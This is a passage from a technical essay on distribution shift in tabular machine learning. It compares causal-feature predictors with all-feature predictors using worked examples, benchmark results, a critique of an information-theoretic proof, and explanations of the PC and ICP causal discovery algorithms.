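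The choice of validation data also matters for ordinary models. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight large tabular tasks, with 10,000 to about ten million training examples. In the flight-delay task, the training data run from 2016 to 2022 and the test data are from 2024. They chose settings and stopping times on data from either the training period or 2023. With small training sets, the choice usually made little difference to test accuracy. From around a million examples, tuning on the training period could reduce it. On flight delays, weather and cooking times, neural networks tuned this way kept improving on the training distribution as the data grew but got worse on the shifted test data. When they were tuned on shifted validation data, test performance generally held steady or improved. Boosted trees were less sensitive to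 the choice.

One reason was model size. Selecting networks on validation data from the training period led to ever larger networks as the data grew, while about 100,000 parameters were enough for most tasks on the shifted data. Out-of-domain validation can therefore make ordinary training more robust too, without an invariance penalty, so a fair test of IRM would have to use the same validation data for both methods. Rubachev and colleagues did not test invariance methods.

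Their validation data came from a period close to the test period, and many modellers have no data like that. A modeller without data from the new domain can still hold out a whole training domain, for example by training on seven regions and choosing settings on the eighth. *Beyond IID* does this for its grouped tasks, keeping whole groups together when it splits the training data for validation. Holding out a domain leaves IRM with one fewer to train on, unless the modeller retrains on all eight regions after choosing the settings.

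## Do real domains differ in their inputs or in how outcomes depend on them?

Restricting a model to causes of the outcome and training it with an invariance penalty are both meant to protect against changes in how the outcome depends on the features. If a new domain differs only in its inputs, neither improves a model that has already learned the right relationship. The case for causal predictors therefore depends partly on which kind of shift occurs between real states, years and groups of people.

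### When only the inputs change

Let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with features x, where x includes every measured feature. For any predictor f, the expected squared error in the new domain is

E_new[(Y − f(X))²] = E_new[Var_new(Y | X)] + E_new[(m_new(X) − f(X))²].

The first part is noise that no predictor using these features can remove. The second is the distance between f and the best possible prediction in the new domain. Under covariate shift on all the features, m_new equals m_old, so the second part is zero for a model that learned m_old exactly, no matter how much the mix of inputs has changed. Dropping features then cannot lower the error.

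This argument assumes a well-specified model, one that can represent the true relationship, and training data that cover the inputs in the new domain. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose X is X(2 − X), and half the patients in the training data took a dose of 0 and half a dose of 1. A straight line fits the data perfectly. If patients in the new domain take a dose of 2, the line predicts a benefit of 2, but the true benefit is 0. A model that ignores the dose predicts 0.5 for everybody, which is closer. The drug works the same way in both domains, but the line is the wrong shape and the training data contain no doses above 1. Restricting the model to causes would not have prevented the mistake, because the dose is a cause.

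Now let S be the causes and c(S) the best prediction from them, and suppose the outcome depends on S in the same way in both domains. Applying the formula to both predictors shows that the causes predict better when

E_new[(m_new(X) − m_old(X))²] > E_new[(m_new(X) − c(S))²].

The left side measures how outdated the all-features predictions have become. The right side measures how much the other features would still add if the model used them correctly in the new domain. In the earlier example with two causes and two effects, the left side is t²/9 and the right side is 2/3, so they are equal at t = √6, the same threshold as before.

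There are four possible combinations:

| Outcome given all features | Outcome given the causes | Better predictor, with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | All features, or a tie |
| Same | Changed | All features, or a tie |
| Changed | Same | Causes, if the change is large enough |
| Changed | Changed | Could be either |

The second combination can occur when one cause is missing but another feature is a good proxy for it. Only the third gives causes a dependable advantage, so using them is justified only if the relationship between the outcome and the causes has stayed the same, even when there is evidence of outcome-conditional shift.

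### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Suppose a model uses only age. In the original domain, 70% of people are young and 30% are old, and the model's error rate is 10% for the young and 30% for the old. Its total error is 16%. In the new domain, 30% are young and 70% are old, and the error rate is still 10% for the young but 40% for the old. The total error is now 31%, a rise of 15 points.

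With the new age mix and the old error rates, the total would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. The age mix therefore accounts for 8 points of the rise, and the changed outcome among old people for the other 7. But the split depends on the order of the two steps. With the old age mix and the new error rates, the total would be 19%, so the changed outcome would account for 3 points and the age mix for 12.

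Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing outcomes in a population between the two. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the features in the old and new domains, this shared distribution has a density proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the age example, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for young people and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for old people, so the shared population is half young and half old. The rise in error then has three terms:

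| What changes | Error before | Error after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age mix, from old domain to shared | 16% | 20% | 4 points |
| Outcome given age, with the shared mix | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Age mix, from shared to new domain | 25% | 31% | 6 points |

This method attributes 10 points to differences in the inputs and 5 to differences in how the outcome depends on them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions are possible, but the choice made little difference to the conclusions in their experiments.

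The comparison needs overlap between the domains. If the old domain has nobody over 80, we cannot tell from its data whether the outcome has changed for that group. The shared distribution includes only the kinds of people found in both domains. The third term covers everyone else, so the method counts poor predictions for them as input shift, even if the outcome's mechanism has also changed for them.

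With many features, a table of groups is impractical. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which domain each case came from. They weight each case from the old domain by its estimated probability of coming from the new one, and vice versa, after adjusting for the sizes of the two samples. Cases that the classifier cannot confidently place therefore count most. The method needs some outcomes from the new domain, but fewer than training a new model there would require.

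They tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as a feature, then applied it in Maryland, where education levels differ. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in how employment depended on the features the model used. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

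In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or younger, and the new domain was the general population. The third term was the largest, which suggested a need for data on older people. Training on a sample of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

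In a test with satellite images, reducing one kind of shift increased another. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) learns a representation of the images whose distribution looks the same in both domains. This reduced the loss of accuracy from changes in the representation's distribution. But the relationship between the representation and the label changed more, and DANN was no more accurate in the new domain than ordinary training.

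The decomposition measures how much a particular model's performance drops, not how much the world changed. Suppose a model answers "no" for a group whose risk of disease falls from 30% to 10%. The relationship between the features and the outcome has changed a lot, but the model's error has fallen. Improvements in one group can also cancel losses in another, so the middle term can be zero even when the relationship has changed.

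### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to their WhyShift benchmark. Three of its five datasets come from the US census survey and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained more than 86,000 models with 22 algorithms. The next table shows seven pairs of domains they chose to represent a wide range of shifts. The drop is for the best-tuned XGBoost model. The last column shows how well accuracy in the old domain predicted accuracy in the new one across all the algorithms and settings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

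| Prediction task | Old → new domain | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from outcome-conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
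| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Californians, mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by changing the age mix within California, because their natural pairs contained so little pure input shift. Among the natural pairs, only the shift over time was mainly a change in inputs.

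They also report that the drop in accuracy was mainly due to outcome-conditional shift in 80% of 169 pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it explained more than half the drop in 87% of pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70%. The paper describes the 169 both as pairs with a drop of more than 8 points and as all the possible pairs in its selected settings. The second description matches the number of new domains in the six natural settings (50 + 50 + 50 + 13 + 3 + 3). If it is right, 150 of the pairs compare another state or territory with one of just three states (California, Mississippi or Nebraska), so they are far from independent.

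A later version of the study, from August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 90,000 model configurations. Outcome-conditional shift was still the most common kind. Many of the 45 methods were designed for robustness, but these did no better than ordinary ones.

Nastl and Hardt's advice to train the best possible model on all available features relies on accuracy in the training domain being a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. The R² column shows that it was a good guide for the two pairs dominated by input shift, but a weaker one for the others and almost useless for accidents in Oregon. The share of outcome-conditional shift doesn't fully explain this pattern, since the taxi pair has the highest share but a higher R² than the accident pair.

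### Adding a feature instead of removing some

Liu and colleagues suspect that outcome-conditional shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing. An image, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. To see what was missing in the income task, they trained one model on each domain, compared their predictions on the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to describe where the models disagreed most. The California and Puerto Rico models disagreed most about college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

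Jobs like these often depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mostly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop from California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California hardly changed, so ordinary validation there would have given little reason to include the feature.

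Adding the same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where accuracy was 9.9 points lower than in California and outcome-conditional shift explained 65% of the drop. A variable that explains the difference between two places may therefore not help explain the difference between two others.

The Puerto Rico case fits the fourth combination in the earlier table better than the third. If language affects earnings and the data omit it, the relationship between income and the measured causes, such as education, can also change between California and Puerto Rico. Restricting the model to those causes would not restore a stable relationship, whereas adding English proficiency nearly did. Outcome-conditional shift of this kind is therefore a reason to measure more variables rather than drop some of those already measured.

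Another remedy is to collect outcomes from the new domain. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data of five ordinary models. Accuracy improved more when the examples came from the group where the two domains differed most than when they were drawn at random.

### 7,650 shifts between states

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers many more pairs. The study used the three census tasks from WhyShift, with each of 51 states and territories as the old domain and each of the other 50 as the new one. That gives 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 shifts, for which the study trained 261,000 model configurations.

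They thought a language model's general knowledge might partly make up for missing variables. They wrote each table row as simple sentences, such as "The age is 45", and used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network then made predictions from the embedding. To compare methods, they counted how often each one came first, including only shifts where the best method beat the second best by more than one percentage point.

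| Task | Embeddings | Embeddings, then further training on 32 examples from the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Even the version in the first column used 32 labelled examples from the new state to choose its settings, so neither version tests how well a model generalizes to a place with no labelled examples. Zeng and colleagues consider that kind of generalization impossible when the place is completely unknown.

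Further training helped most where outcome-conditional shift was strong. For public health insurance, it improved performance by 5.4 points on average in the 500 worst shifts, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550. One would expect this if the relationship learned in the old state no longer held and a few new outcomes helped to correct it. The study did not compare causes with other features, and it left out invariance methods because they require several training domains.

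### The worst case and the typical state

The minimax theorem gives a guarantee for the worst distribution in a class, but real states may look nothing like that distribution. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (Namkoong) examines this for distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. For models trained in California, the worst-case distribution matched none of the real target states well.

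For public health insurance, Namkoong's group also trained boosted trees on a worst-case distribution computed with DRO. Accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 target states but fell considerably across the states overall. DRO is not a causal method, and its class of distributions differs from the one in the theorem. But the result illustrates how much guarding against the worst case can reduce overall accuracy when most new domains are not close to that case.

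### What kind of shift do the sixteen tasks have?

WhyShift's results don't transfer directly to Nastl and Hardt's sixteen tasks. Its income task has nine features, while theirs has 23, and leaving out features can turn covariate shift into outcome-conditional shift. WhyShift also trains on one state at a time. Nastl and Hardt train their income models on eight regions, so their training data already include some of the variation between places.

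The drops are mostly smaller too. Gardner and colleagues found that well-tuned boosted trees dropped only 1.25 points on the income task. Of the fourteen tasks that Nastl and Hardt took from TableShift, only ASSISTments, College Scorecard and public coverage had a drop of more than 8 points. A small drop doesn't rule out a change in how the outcome depends on the features, but it limits how much that change hurt the all-features predictor on balance.

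Some indirect evidence suggests that the shift in the diabetes task is mild. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several popular datasets, including the health survey behind the diabetes task, and tested them on the smallest. They computed the relative regret, the percentage by which a model's error in the new group exceeds the error of the best model of the same type for that group. For example, a model with an error of 20% where 16% was achievable has a relative regret of 25%. Unlike the shift gap, this measure doesn't increase just because the new group is harder to predict. The relative regret was small in all these datasets, which suggests that outcomes depended on the inputs in mostly the same way in both groups.

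Other tasks probably have substantial outcome-conditional shift. The public coverage models are trained on people without disabilities and tested on people with disabilities, for whom accuracy is 14.5 points lower. A disability can qualify someone for public insurance, so two people with the same income and age may have different chances of coverage if only one has a disability. This means that disability, the variable that defines the domains, directly affects the outcome, which violates a condition of the theorem. The relationship between coverage and its other causes also changes between the domains.

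The hypertension task has a similar problem. Its models are trained on people who are underweight or of normal weight and tested on people who are overweight or obese. If weight is not a feature, people who give the same answers are likely to have a different risk in the new domain, because excess weight raises blood pressure. If weight is a feature, its values in the training data and the new domain do not overlap. In either case, knowing which features are causes does not show how much the extra weight affects the risk.

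Gardner and colleagues also found that, across their tasks and models, accuracy in the old domain and the change in the frequency of the outcome together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new domain. This doesn't show which kind of shift is present, because either kind can change that frequency.

### Are the domains reweightings of one another?

A short calculation shows how far Nastl and Hardt's remark about positive reweightings can explain their results. Let w(x, y) be the factor by which cases with features x and outcome y become more or less common in the new domain. For people with features x, Bayes' rule gives

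new odds of "yes" = old odds of "yes" × w(x, yes) / w(x, no).

The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" when the odds of "yes" exceed 1. Under covariate shift, w(x, yes) = w(x, no), so the odds stay the same and so does the classifier.

The remark is also correct if labels are noise-free, meaning that examples with the same features always have the same outcome. The odds are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change them. Assuming noise-free labels may be reasonable for clear photos of animals, but it is a poor approximation for the income task, where people with identical survey answers can easily earn different amounts.

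In general, the remark is false. Suppose 40% of people with certain features have a disease, so the odds are 2 to 3. If reweighting makes those with the disease twice as common relative to those without it, the odds become 4 to 3 and the risk rises to 57%. The best prediction for these people changes from "no" to "yes", although every weight is positive. Without a condition on the weights, the premise is too weak to support the conclusion, because any two domains in which the same combinations of features and outcomes can occur are positive reweightings of each other, even if their best classifiers are very different.

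The best yes-or-no answer often stays the same even when the risks change. For a group with a 10% risk, the odds are 1 to 9, so the best answer stays "no" until people with the disease become more than nine times as common relative to people without it. If most people's risks are far from 50%, moderate outcome-conditional shift will change few of these answers. But any change in the odds makes the predicted risks wrong. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy, so their results could look stable even where the risks had changed.

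When the weights do depend only on the features and no kind of case becomes more than W times as common, a model whose error is within ε of the best possible in the old domain is also within W·ε of the best possible in the new one. In the age example, old people go from 30% to 70% of the population, so W is about 2.3. If outcomes had depended on age in the same way in both domains, a model with error 1 point above the best possible in the old domain would have been at most 2.3 points above it in the new one.

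This explanation is plausible for tasks with mild shifts, such as diabetes, but probably not for public coverage, where a disability changes a person's chance of being insured. Models using all features still predicted public coverage at least as well as models using only the causes. This can happen because the relationship between coverage and its causes probably changed too.

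## Can hidden causes explain why extra features help?

A change in how common or variable a hidden cause is can alter the relationship between an outcome and its measured causes, even when every equation linking the variables stays the same. A proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the hidden cause without affecting the outcome, can then make predictions more accurate and more stable across domains.

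### A proxy for a hidden cause

Take an invented study of earnings. Let U be the wealth of a person's family, which nobody recorded, X years of schooling, Y earnings, and W the number of books in the childhood home, all measured as deviations from an average:

- X := U + A
- Y := X + U + B
- W := U + C

The noise terms A, B and C are independent, with variances 1, 1 and 0.25. U has variance v, which is 1 in the training domain and 4 in the new one, where families differ more in wealth. The three equations are the same in both domains.

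A model that uses only the cause, X, also has to guess U from X. In the training domain, U and A contribute equally to the variance of X, so the best linear guess is X/2 and the prediction is 1.5X. The prediction error is U/2 − A/2 + B, and its expected square is

v/4 + 1/4 + 1,

which is 1.5 in the training domain and 2.25 in the new one.

If the model also has W, its best guess at U is (X + 4W)/6. W gets four times the weight of X because its noise has a quarter of the variance. The prediction becomes X + (X + 4W)/6, with an error of U/6 − A/6 − 2C/3 + B. The expected square is now

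(v + 5)/36 + 1,

or 1.17 in the training domain and 1.25 in the new one.

| Predictor | Error, v = 1 | Error, v = 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient, 1 × X | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Best fit with X alone | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Best fit with X and W | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Best fit with X and U | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Books (W) have no effect on earnings in this example, yet including them lowers the error in both domains and makes the increase in error from one domain to the other nine times smaller. Adding W reduces the share of U that ends up in the prediction error from a half to a sixth, and squaring the error turns that factor of three into nine.

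In the new domain, the best prediction from X alone would be 1.8X instead of 1.5X, so this is an outcome-conditional shift. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. The distribution of the outcome given the features is an average over the hidden confounder's possible values, weighted by how likely each value is given those features, so the distribution changes when those weights change.

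The causal coefficient does worst here because it does not account for the link between schooling and family wealth. Its minimax guarantee requires an intervention that breaks that link, or extreme variation in schooling. Even if somebody assigned schooling at random, with the same variance as in training and v = 1, the model with W would have an error of 1.28, compared with 2 for the causal coefficient and 2.5 for 1.5X.

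### When the proxy stops working

These results assume that the equation for W stays the same. Suppose books become cheaper, so that every home in the new domain has s more units of them at the same level of wealth. This adds 4s²/9 to the error of the model with W. That model remains better than the one with X alone until s reaches 0.87 if v is still 1, or 1.5 if v rises to 4. So when the hidden cause changes more, W is still worth including under a larger shift in its own equation.

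*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes the same argument about laboratory values, which are proxies for a patient's condition, and survey answers, which are proxies for preferences or local circumstances. Changes in measurement or reporting can make either kind of proxy less reliable. When some causes are missing from the data, no single set of features is best for every shift.

A hidden confounder doesn't always make predictions unstable, either. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a confounded association can carry over to other populations if the confounder affects both variables through stable biological mechanisms. In the earnings example, 1.5X remains the best prediction from schooling alone as long as v stays at 1.

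Some researchers try to remove the influence of hidden confounders instead of using proxies for them. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) warns that boosted trees can fit patterns that a confounder produces and then fail when the confounding changes. Its method makes the trees learn more slowly from the combinations of features with the most variation, on the assumption that a confounder affecting many features will show up there. This can make sense when the link between the confounder and the features is likely to break. In the earnings example the link still holds, and removing the confounder's influence completely would leave the causal coefficient, which has an error of 5 in the new domain.

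*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, proxies also make it possible to work out a treatment's effect in a new domain where the hidden confounder has a different distribution.

### Simpson's paradox across domains

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden confounding explains why ordinary training performs about as well as methods designed for new domains, and why models do better with all features than with causes alone. The paper proposes that domains differ because the distribution of a hidden confounder differs, so a model has to learn relationships specific to each domain because the invariant ones are not enough.

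Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The outcome rises with X in each domain, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled data predicted that it falls, as did IRM, REx and Group DRO. When they added summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, the regression correctly predicted a rise. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

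Equations from another of their simulations can be used to work out how large the effect is:

- X := 0.3U + noise
- Y := X − 2U + noise

U averages −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. If U and the noise terms each have variance 1 within each domain, Y rises by 0.45 per unit of X within a domain. In the pooled data, Y falls by 1.07 per unit of X, because the domain with higher values of X also has a much higher U. In a new domain where U averages 4, the pooled regression has an expected squared error of 37.6. A regression that also uses each domain's average of X has an error of 4.7, because that average reveals the average of U.

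This remedy requires a batch of inputs from the new domain, but no outcomes. Nastl and Hardt's models had no such information, so domain averages cannot explain their results, although proxies recorded for each person could.

### The information decomposition

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general proof, stated in terms of mutual information. I(A;B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about B from learning A, and is zero if the two are independent. I(A;B|C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let Φ be the model's representation of the features, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain. Their first result is

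I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Φ;Y|E) − I(Φ;Y|Ŷ) + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|Φ) + I(Φ;E) − I(Φ;E|Y)].

The first term is the information that the features carry about the outcome within domains. The second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. The four terms in brackets measure, in order, how much the domains differ in the frequency of the outcome, the outcome given the features, the features, and the features given the outcome.

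This equation is correct. Their Proposition 4.2 then states that the four terms cancel exactly if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome, and one of the two causes the other. If so, a model can become more informative only by predicting better within domains, which is the basis for the claim that it must learn domain-specific relationships.

But the terms don't have to cancel. By the chain rule for mutual information,

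I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|Φ) = I(Φ;E) − I(Φ;E|Y) = I(Φ;Y) − I(Φ;Y|E).

The four terms, including the factor of ½, therefore add up to the information that the features carry about the outcome overall minus the information they carry within domains. The proof includes the claims that, for features that cause the outcome, the first of these three differences is never negative and the second is never positive. These two differences are equal, so both claims can be true only when the differences are zero, which makes the proof circular.

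The following counterexample meets the proposition's conditions. There are two domains of equal size, and a hidden risk factor is present for everyone in the second and nobody in the first. The hidden factor makes a measured risk factor more common, so 10% of people have the measured factor in the first domain and 90% in the second. The chance of disease is 10% with neither factor, 50% with one and 90% with both. The measured factor then carries 0.416 bits of information about the disease overall, but only 0.062 bits within each domain. The four terms add up to 0.354 bits instead of zero, and most of the measured factor's information comes from the difference between the domains.

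Proposition 4.3, which concerns proxies, states in part that adding an informative feature increases the information about the outcome within domains. This is true, but it also holds for a feature whose link to the outcome reverses in the new domain. Such a feature is informative in both domains, yet a model trained in the old one would use it wrongly in the new one. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: a yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong has the maximum possible mutual information with the outcome.

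### Impossible estimates

To show that hidden confounding is present in real data, Reddy and colleagues estimated the four kinds of shift on eight TableShift tasks. Here are three of them, with the two differences that the chain rule requires to be equal:

| Task | I(Y;E) | I(Y;E∣X) | Difference | I(X;E) | I(X;E∣Y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.075 | 2.059 | −1.984 | 0.147 | 0.168 | −0.021 |
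| Diabetes | 0.048 | 2.132 | −2.084 | 0.022 | 0.032 | −0.010 |
| ASSISTments | 0.260 | 0.367 | −0.107 | 0.306 | 0.293 | +0.013 |

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so I(Y;E|X) can't exceed one bit, yet seven of its eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. For diabetes the limit is only about 0.6 bits, since most people don't have it. The two differences also disagree, by about 2 for income and diabetes. The estimation method may explain these errors, because it relies on distances between neighbouring data points and was designed for continuous variables, while the outcome, the domain and many of the survey answers are categories.

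Even correct estimates would not show whether hidden causes explain why extra features help, because all four kinds of shift can also appear when the outcome's mechanism changes, as it may in the public coverage task.

Reddy and colleagues presented a later version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their slides, they still include the equality, now as Theorem 2, and answer neither objection. The published abstract of *When Shift Happens* also keeps the central claims. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by the same group, starts from the equality.

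### Accuracy by feature set

The accuracy results do not depend on the faulty proposition. Reddy and colleagues trained five methods on Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets and averaged the results over several TableShift tasks and five random choices of settings:

| Method | Causal, new domain | Arguably causal, new domain | All, new domain | All, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% | 85.22% |
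| Plain neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% | 83.64% |
| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% | 78.40% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% | 71.17% |
| REx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% | 59.74% |

XGBoost gained 7.08 points in the new domains from using all features instead of only the causal ones. The arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes, accounted for 6.80 of those points. The remaining features, which are the most likely to be pure proxies, added only 0.28 points and lowered accuracy for three of the other four methods. XGBoost's drop in accuracy between domains also shrank, from 11.3 points with causal features to 8.1 with arguably causal ones, and was about the same, at 8.2, with all features.

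An average can hide features that matter a lot on one task, and some arguably causal features may also be proxies for hidden causes. Still, these figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the strict causal sets left out real causes.

IRM's low scores are not good evidence that hidden confounding makes invariance fail, because IRM failed at training, regardless of the confounders. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, it averaged 42.5% on diabetes in the training domain, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points across random seeds. Answering "no" for everybody would score about 87%.

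A more direct test would hide a confounder that researchers have recorded. Age, which is missing from the diabetes task's features, would be a good choice. If the other features help partly as clues to age, adding age should reduce the advantage of using all features over using only the causes. Comparing populations with different age distributions would show whether those clues also make predictions more stable.

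### Effects that depend on context

Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, for examples of hidden confounders. One suggestion for the food stamps task was state policy on public assistance, which may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. But policy also determines how low a household's income must be to qualify. This changes the effect of income on receiving food stamps, which is a different problem from confounding.

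The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that causes produce their effects only when the right supporting conditions are present. This may be why smaller classes helped pupils more in Tennessee than in California. In the 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to smaller or larger classes. When California cut class sizes across the state in the 1990s, it had to hire many new teachers quickly, and many of them lacked full qualifications.

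Confounding cannot explain the Tennessee result, because random assignment breaks any link between class size and the pupils' backgrounds. The estimated effect was correct for Tennessee, but it depended on a supply of good teachers that California didn't have. In an equation, the hidden variable multiplies the cause instead of adding to the outcome:

Y := M·X + noise.

Suppose M is 2 everywhere in the old domain and 0.5 everywhere in the new one, and that X and the noise have variance 1. A perfect experiment in the old domain would measure an effect of 2. Predicting 2X gives an error of 1 in the old domain and 3.25 in the new one.

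Extra features are less likely to help here than in the earnings example. Family wealth varied within the training domain, so the model could learn to use books as a proxy for it. M does not vary in the old domain, so a model can't learn how the effect of X depends on M from any amount of data collected there. To predict the results of smaller classes, a model would need training data from schools with and without enough qualified teachers, a feature that distinguishes these schools, and a form that lets the effect of class size differ between them. Boosted trees can learn how the effect differs, but a linear regression can't unless the modeller adds the product of class size and the distinguishing feature.

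## Were the features called causal really the causes?

Hidden causes and changing mechanisms can make a predictor built on causal features fail even when every feature labelled causal really is a cause. But the labels may also be wrong. Researchers can look for an outcome's causes by consulting experts and published studies, or by running an algorithm that infers causes from patterns in the data, and Nastl and Hardt tried both.

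### How expert labels go wrong

In many of the doubtful cases, the feature and the outcome affect each other. Some jobs, such as farm work, are seasonal, so a person's occupation affects the risk of unemployment, but losing a job can also push someone into a new occupation. Being out of work can lead people to join the army, and veterans later have more trouble finding jobs. The strict rule excludes both occupation and military service from the causes of unemployment, although each is probably a real cause.

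A feature measured before the outcome can't be an effect of it. The poverty task takes its features from the first wave of a survey and its outcome, based on income, from the second. Yet Nastl and Hardt label food assistance and Medicaid as effects of the outcome. Receiving either in the first wave is more likely a sign of earlier poverty, which tends to persist.

ASSISTments may have the reverse problem. Its nine causal features appear to include the number of attempts at a question, but the outcome affects that number, because a pupil who answers correctly the first time has no reason to try again.

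Survey questions can also be too coarse to capture a cause. The smoking feature in the diabetes task records whether a person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. Suppose light smokers have a 10% risk of diabetes and heavy smokers 20%. If the people who answer "yes" are half light and half heavy smokers, their risk is 15%. In a place where 80% of them are heavy smokers, the risk is 18%, although smoking affects diabetes in the same way. Marital status has a similar problem, because the research behind calling it a cause concerns stress within marriages, which the survey doesn't measure. Machlanski and colleagues add that a cause recorded with a lot of noise may be of little use for prediction.

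The same feature can have different labels in different tasks:

| Feature | Causal | Arguably causal | Neither cause nor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Food stamps, diabetes, poverty | Unemployment, public coverage, health care use | Income |
| State of residence | Food stamps, voting | Income, unemployment | Public coverage, diabetes, hypertension |

This can be reasonable, since the outcomes differ. But both causal sets for the public coverage task omit US state, which is probably a direct cause of coverage because states set many of the rules for who qualifies for Medicaid.

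### How the PC algorithm works

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers a causal graph from which variables are independent of each other. Suppose the data contain smoking, family history of diabetes, diabetes and hypertension. Smoking and family history are unrelated, each raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of hypertension. The algorithm then works as follows:

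1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two that are independent. This removes the line between smoking and family history.
3. Test the remaining pairs again among people who have the same value of one other variable, then of two, and so on. Among people with the same diabetes status, smoking is independent of hypertension, and so is family history. Both lines disappear.
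4. Find two unlinked variables with a common neighbour. Smoking and family history are both linked to diabetes, but they were independent before the algorithm held diabetes fixed. Only a common effect fits this pattern, so both arrows point into diabetes.
5. Add any other arrows that follow. If hypertension caused diabetes, smoking and hypertension would have been independent in step 2. They weren't, so the arrow runs from diabetes to hypertension.

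Without family history, step 4 finds nothing. Smoking could cause diabetes, which could then cause hypertension. The chain could also run in reverse, or diabetes could cause both smoking and hypertension. All three graphs imply the same independences, so PC leaves the lines without arrows and reports no causes of diabetes.

PC assumes there are no hidden confounders. Fast causal inference (FCI) drops this assumption and therefore draws fewer conclusions. In the example, it could not rule out that a hidden variable explains the link between smoking and diabetes, so it would not report smoking as a cause.

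The tests are another source of error. Nastl and Hardt divided each continuous variable into five groups because their data mix categories with continuous measurements. People in the same age group still differ in age, so two features that both depend on age can look directly linked.

### How invariant causal prediction works

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses differences between domains to look for causal features. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in all training domains. It then returns only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

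Taking the intersection makes the method conservative. If its assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the set of true parents has at least a 95% chance of passing. When it does, the intersection contains only true parents, but it may omit some or all of them.

One of two reasons ICP can return no features is that too many subsets pass its test, since it keeps only the features that all passing subsets share. Suppose education and income are so closely related that either can replace the other. If education with smoking passes, and income with smoking passes, ICP returns only smoking. If the outcome is equally common in every domain, the empty set also passes, so the result is always empty.

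Weak tests make this worse, because a subset that passes by mistake can remove a true direct cause from the answer. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome with two causes, one effect and increasing numbers of irrelevant features. With 10,000 observations in each of two domains, ICP found exactly the right causes in 97% of runs with five irrelevant features, 9% with six and none with seven. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added feature.

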